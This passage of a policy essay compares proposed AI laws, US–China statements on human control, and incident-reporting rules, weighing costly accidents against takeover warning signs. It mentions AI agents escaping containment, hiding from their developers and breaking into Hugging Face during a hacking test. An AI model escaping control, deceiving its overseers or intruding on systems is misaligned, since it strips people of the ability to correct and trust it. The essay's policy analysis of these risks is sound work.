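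But Sanders and Casar don't use the word "extinction" in the summary or in their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Their main argument is that people could lose control of AI. In the announcement, they cite that summer's break-ins and warn that AI-designed bioweapons could kill tens of millions of people, a catastrophe humanity could survive. The summary describes a ban on AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which might leave everyone alive. So a politician can argue for the most drastic remedy without claiming that AI will kill everyone.

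The other half of Sanders and Casar's definition is harder to apply. It covers any system that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models arguably do that already, so a strict reading could require their destruction. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains a similar phrase but covers only AI that can also work autonomously for long periods and could change itself in ways that escape human control. Sanders and Casar would ban a system that met either of their two tests.

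A ban would also need other countries to join, and the two leading AI powers have agreed on much less. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

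Even if both governments keep their word, "human control" doesn't specify which humans, so a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy it. Bessent's version covers only military decisions, and an officer who approves a target every few seconds is involved but decides little.

Incident reports make more sense for harm that people survive, because there will be later incidents to prepare for. The EU Code requires a root cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Recovery plans, such as keeping switches that only people can operate, also suit this kind of harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they will respond to an incident, but they don't require hospitals or ports to prepare for one.

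The natural remedy for failures that nobody can foresee is to limit what a system can do and who can use it. The Code's examples include giving access only to vetted users at first and widening it as evidence accumulates.

### Can one set of rules serve everyone?

Many measures would help whichever danger turns out to be real. Better containment would have prevented the $2 billion escape, and it could also stop a more capable agent from doing something worse. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is concerned with preventing existential catastrophe, but it calls a bill that also deals with jobs and civil liberties "an exciting step". Politicians who disagree about extinction could vote for the same tests for different reasons.

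It is harder to write one reporting rule that covers both large accidents and warning signs of an AI takeover. A threshold of $1 billion in damage makes sense for learning from large accidents. Someone worried about a future takeover would care more about an agent that hid from its developer and did no damage, because that could be the only warning. But if companies had to report every unintended action, the important cases might get lost among thousands of reports of deleted files and unwanted purchases. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by keeping two lists of incidents that companies must report, one for costly accidents and another for escapes and deception that cause no damage.

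The conflict over a pause is much harder to resolve. OpenAI wrote in August that more capable models can "both strengthen cyberdefenses and enable attacks". A company might, for example, have nearly finished a model that could find security holes in hospital software faster than any human team. Someone mainly worried about ordinary cyberattacks would want hospitals to have it quickly. Someone worried about unforeseen failures might let a few security teams use it, but not let it change hospital systems by itself. Sanders and Casar's pause would probably stop the company from finishing it.

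Suppose the pause lasts a year and leads to 1,000 extra deaths from attacks on hospitals. Counting only people alive today, it would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than:

*1,000 ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 1 in 8 million*

Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will think a pause could easily reduce the risk by that much. Someone who expects a pause to hand the lead to a less careful developer may think it would increase the risk. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people would still disagree even if everyone accepted the figure of 1,000 deaths.

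Lawmakers could exempt defensive tools from the pause. But a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for its security team can also find them for an attacker, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test.
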